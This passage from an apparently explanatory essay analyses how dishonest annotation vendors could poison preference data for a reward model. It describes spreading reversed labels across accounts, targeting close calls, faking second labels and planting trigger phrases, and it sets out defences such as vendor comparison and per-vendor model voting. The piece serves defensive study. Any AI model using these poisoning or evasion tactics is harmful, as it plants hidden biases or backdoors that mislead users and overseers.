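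The cap and the random assignment may protect the buyer more than the test does. To find 250 labels to reverse among 500 random pairs, the annotator needs a feature that appears in at least half of them, such as a prompt that asks for advice. About 100,000 pairs in the whole order would have that feature, and the other annotators would have judged nearly all of them honestly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor. That would be 1,000 pairs in this order, twice as many as one account can judge.

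### A vendor spreads 250 reversals over ten accounts

A dishonest vendor controls ten of its 100 accounts and reverses 25 labels in each. Five per cent of each account's labels are now wrong, so about 2.5 of its 50 second labels fall on reversed pairs. The expected number of disagreements rises from 13.5 to

13.5 + 2.5 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 14.65.

That is about a third of a standard deviation, so none of the ten accounts will look unusual to the buyer. Buying more second labels wouldn't solve the problem. Even with a second label for every pair, each of these accounts would have about 146.5 disagreements, only 1.2 standard deviations above the average of 135.

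A careful vendor can do better still by reversing only close calls. If honest people split evenly on a pair, a second label disagrees with the first half the time, whether or not someone reversed it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose a detective knows the true odds that people prefer one answer, and thinks beforehand that a single label is equally likely to be honest or reversed. The detective's best guess is then wrong with probability

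1 / (1 + e^|d|),

where d is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 90% of people prefer A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the guess is wrong 10% of the time. If people split evenly, it is wrong half the time. Luo and colleagues also show that a detective can find every reversed label in a large dataset if the odds on every pair are clear enough. For 200,000 pairs, that means odds of more than 200,000 to 1. Hardly any preference is that one-sided.

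The buyer is more likely to detect this by comparing vendors than by comparing individual annotators. Suppose one of the two answers names a shop in 10% of the pairs, and honest annotators choose that answer half the time. Each of the ten accounts receives about 50 such pairs and reverses the 25 judgements that went against the shop. The vendor's 100 accounts receive about 5,000 such pairs and favour the shop in 55% of them. The other three vendors favour it in 50% of their 15,000. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points, so a difference of five points stands out clearly.

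This comparison uses all the labels, not only the checked ones, and because the pairs were assigned at random, the vendors should have received similar ones. The buyer can repeat it for thousands of words and features as soon as the labels are in. The buyer would see that one vendor favours shops, but not whether a bribe or a badly worded instruction caused this. Having experts judge some of the disputed pairs won't settle the question if those pairs are close calls, so the buyer may need to audit the vendor's messages and training material. The comparison also misses any pattern the buyer hasn't thought to measure.

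This attack does little damage even if the buyer misses it, because the 250 reversals raise support for the shop across all 20,000 pairs from 50% to only 51.25%. The vendor could have more influence on a rarer subject by using all its accounts. Suppose 1,000 pairs offer a choice between an answer that names the garden centre and one that doesn't, and honest annotators split evenly. The vendor's annotators see about 250 of these pairs and choose the garden centre every time. The garden centre then wins about 625 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the reward model learns odds of about 5 to 3 in its favour.

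If honest people chose the garden centre only 27% of the time, however, it would win about 45% of the comparisons and still lose. A vendor that supplied the whole order could make it win every time. Using four vendors therefore limits a dishonest one mostly to changing close results, as long as the other three are honest and the work doesn't need a specialist who works for only one of them.

### When second labels don't help

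The buyer hired the 40 checkers itself because a dishonest vendor that also supplied the second labels could fabricate them. A careless vendor might copy the first labels, leaving an account with no disagreements in 50 comparisons. An honest annotator would have that result about one time in seven million, so the buyer should investigate unusually high agreement as well as unusually low agreement. A more careful vendor would make the two labels differ on a random 27% of pairs, matching the rate the buyer expects from honest annotators.

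Annotators also need to judge pairs independently. The summarisation project had a shared chat room where annotators could discuss difficult comparisons. This probably improved the labels, but a dishonest annotator could use such a room to persuade others to give the same wrong answer. The buyer can allow questions about the instructions but ask annotators not to discuss pairs that are still being labelled.

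Second labels work badly for written demonstrations. If two gardeners each write advice on plants for a dark hallway, their texts will differ even if both are honest, so the buyer has no normal rate of disagreement to compare with. A second demonstration also costs far more than a second label on a preference pair. The buyer can instead ask a second gardener to approve or reject the first one's text. That catches bad advice, but good advice that mentions a particular garden centre will pass.

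The annotators in this purchase can only choose between answers that the buyer supplied, but someone who writes demonstrations can also plant a trigger phrase in them. A low cap per account is therefore more useful for demonstrations. If each account is limited to 20 demonstrations, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned ones has to control at least 13 accounts.

### One model per vendor

A buyer can also limit a corrupt vendor's influence without identifying the vendor. Suppose the buyer divides the order among nine vendors, with about 22,000 pairs each, and trains a separate model on each vendor's labels. The nine models then vote to choose between two answers. At worst, a corrupt vendor controls its own model's vote. It can switch that vote from the leading answer to the other, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of more than 2c votes therefore survives c corrupt vendors.

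If seven models vote for the aspidistra and two for lavender, two corrupt vendors could change the result to 5 to 4, but the aspidistra would still win. A third could make lavender win. If the 7 to 2 vote may already include models trained on corrupt vendors' data, but no more than two, the buyer can conclude that honest labels from all nine vendors would have produced the same winner. With four vendors, the buyer could draw that conclusion about one corrupt vendor only if the vote were unanimous.

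The voting rule comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which used it for image classifiers. The method divides the training examples into groups with a fixed formula and trains one classifier on each group, so each example that an attacker adds or removes can affect only one classifier. With nine such groups, though, 250 reversed labels would almost certainly reach all nine, and the rule would guarantee nothing. Dividing the data by vendor instead keeps all of one vendor's poisoned examples in one group, however many there are. The separation fails if two vendors share a corrupt subcontractor, which then controls two votes.

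*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the rule also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, provided that the attacker has to poison training data to make the trigger work. A prompt about a dark hallway gets nine votes like any other prompt, and the buyer doesn't need to know that it is a trigger.

Each model learns from less data, however, which can make it much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, Levine and Feizi classified 70% of test images correctly with 50 groups and 56% with 250. With 50 groups, at least half of the test images were classified correctly and provably would still be if up to nine training images were added or removed.

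The method did much better against attackers who can change only labels. In this version, the system first learns general features from all the photographs without their labels, and each classifier then learns from its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups, the vote was right 89% of the time, and half of the test images were provably safe against 392 reversed labels. The invented purchase resembles this version because the buyer supplies all the prompts and answers and the vendors supply only the labels, but the numbers may not carry over from photographs to preferences.

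*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by using each training example in several classifiers, in a fixed pattern. There may not be much more to gain. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

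Voting suits classifiers better than text generators because a classifier has only a few possible answers. Nine chatbots may all recommend an aspidistra in nine different sentences, so no sentence gets more than one vote. They can vote on one token at a time instead, but every model then has to wait for each result before continuing, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tested voting with language models. Their best results came from a task much like classification, in which an AI agent chose the right tool. They trained 500 small models on 100 examples each. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% before training. In a typical case, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a different valid tool call. But running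 all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel brings the time back down but requires hundreds of processors.

The guarantees were much weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models using a public set of preference pairs and calculated how much of an answer an attacker could not change. With plain voting, this was about six tokens on average if the attacker poisoned one pair, and half a token or less with nine. A better voting method raised the first figure to about eight.

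Voting worked better in practice than these guarantees suggest. In a test that poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. The poison had presumably reached all 20 models, so the guarantee can't explain this result, and a different attack might succeed more often.

A buyer of preference pairs could use voting in the reward model, where it works best. Nine reward models each choose the better of two answers, and the buyer trains one chatbot on the results. Users then wait for one model instead of nine. The guarantee covers each vote but not the finished chatbot, which learns from many votes. Some of those votes end 5 to 4, and a single corrupt vendor could reverse them. The buyer could ignore every vote with a lead of less than five, but it would lose many of the close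 comparisons it hired people to judge, and a corrupt vendor could still influence which votes it ignored.
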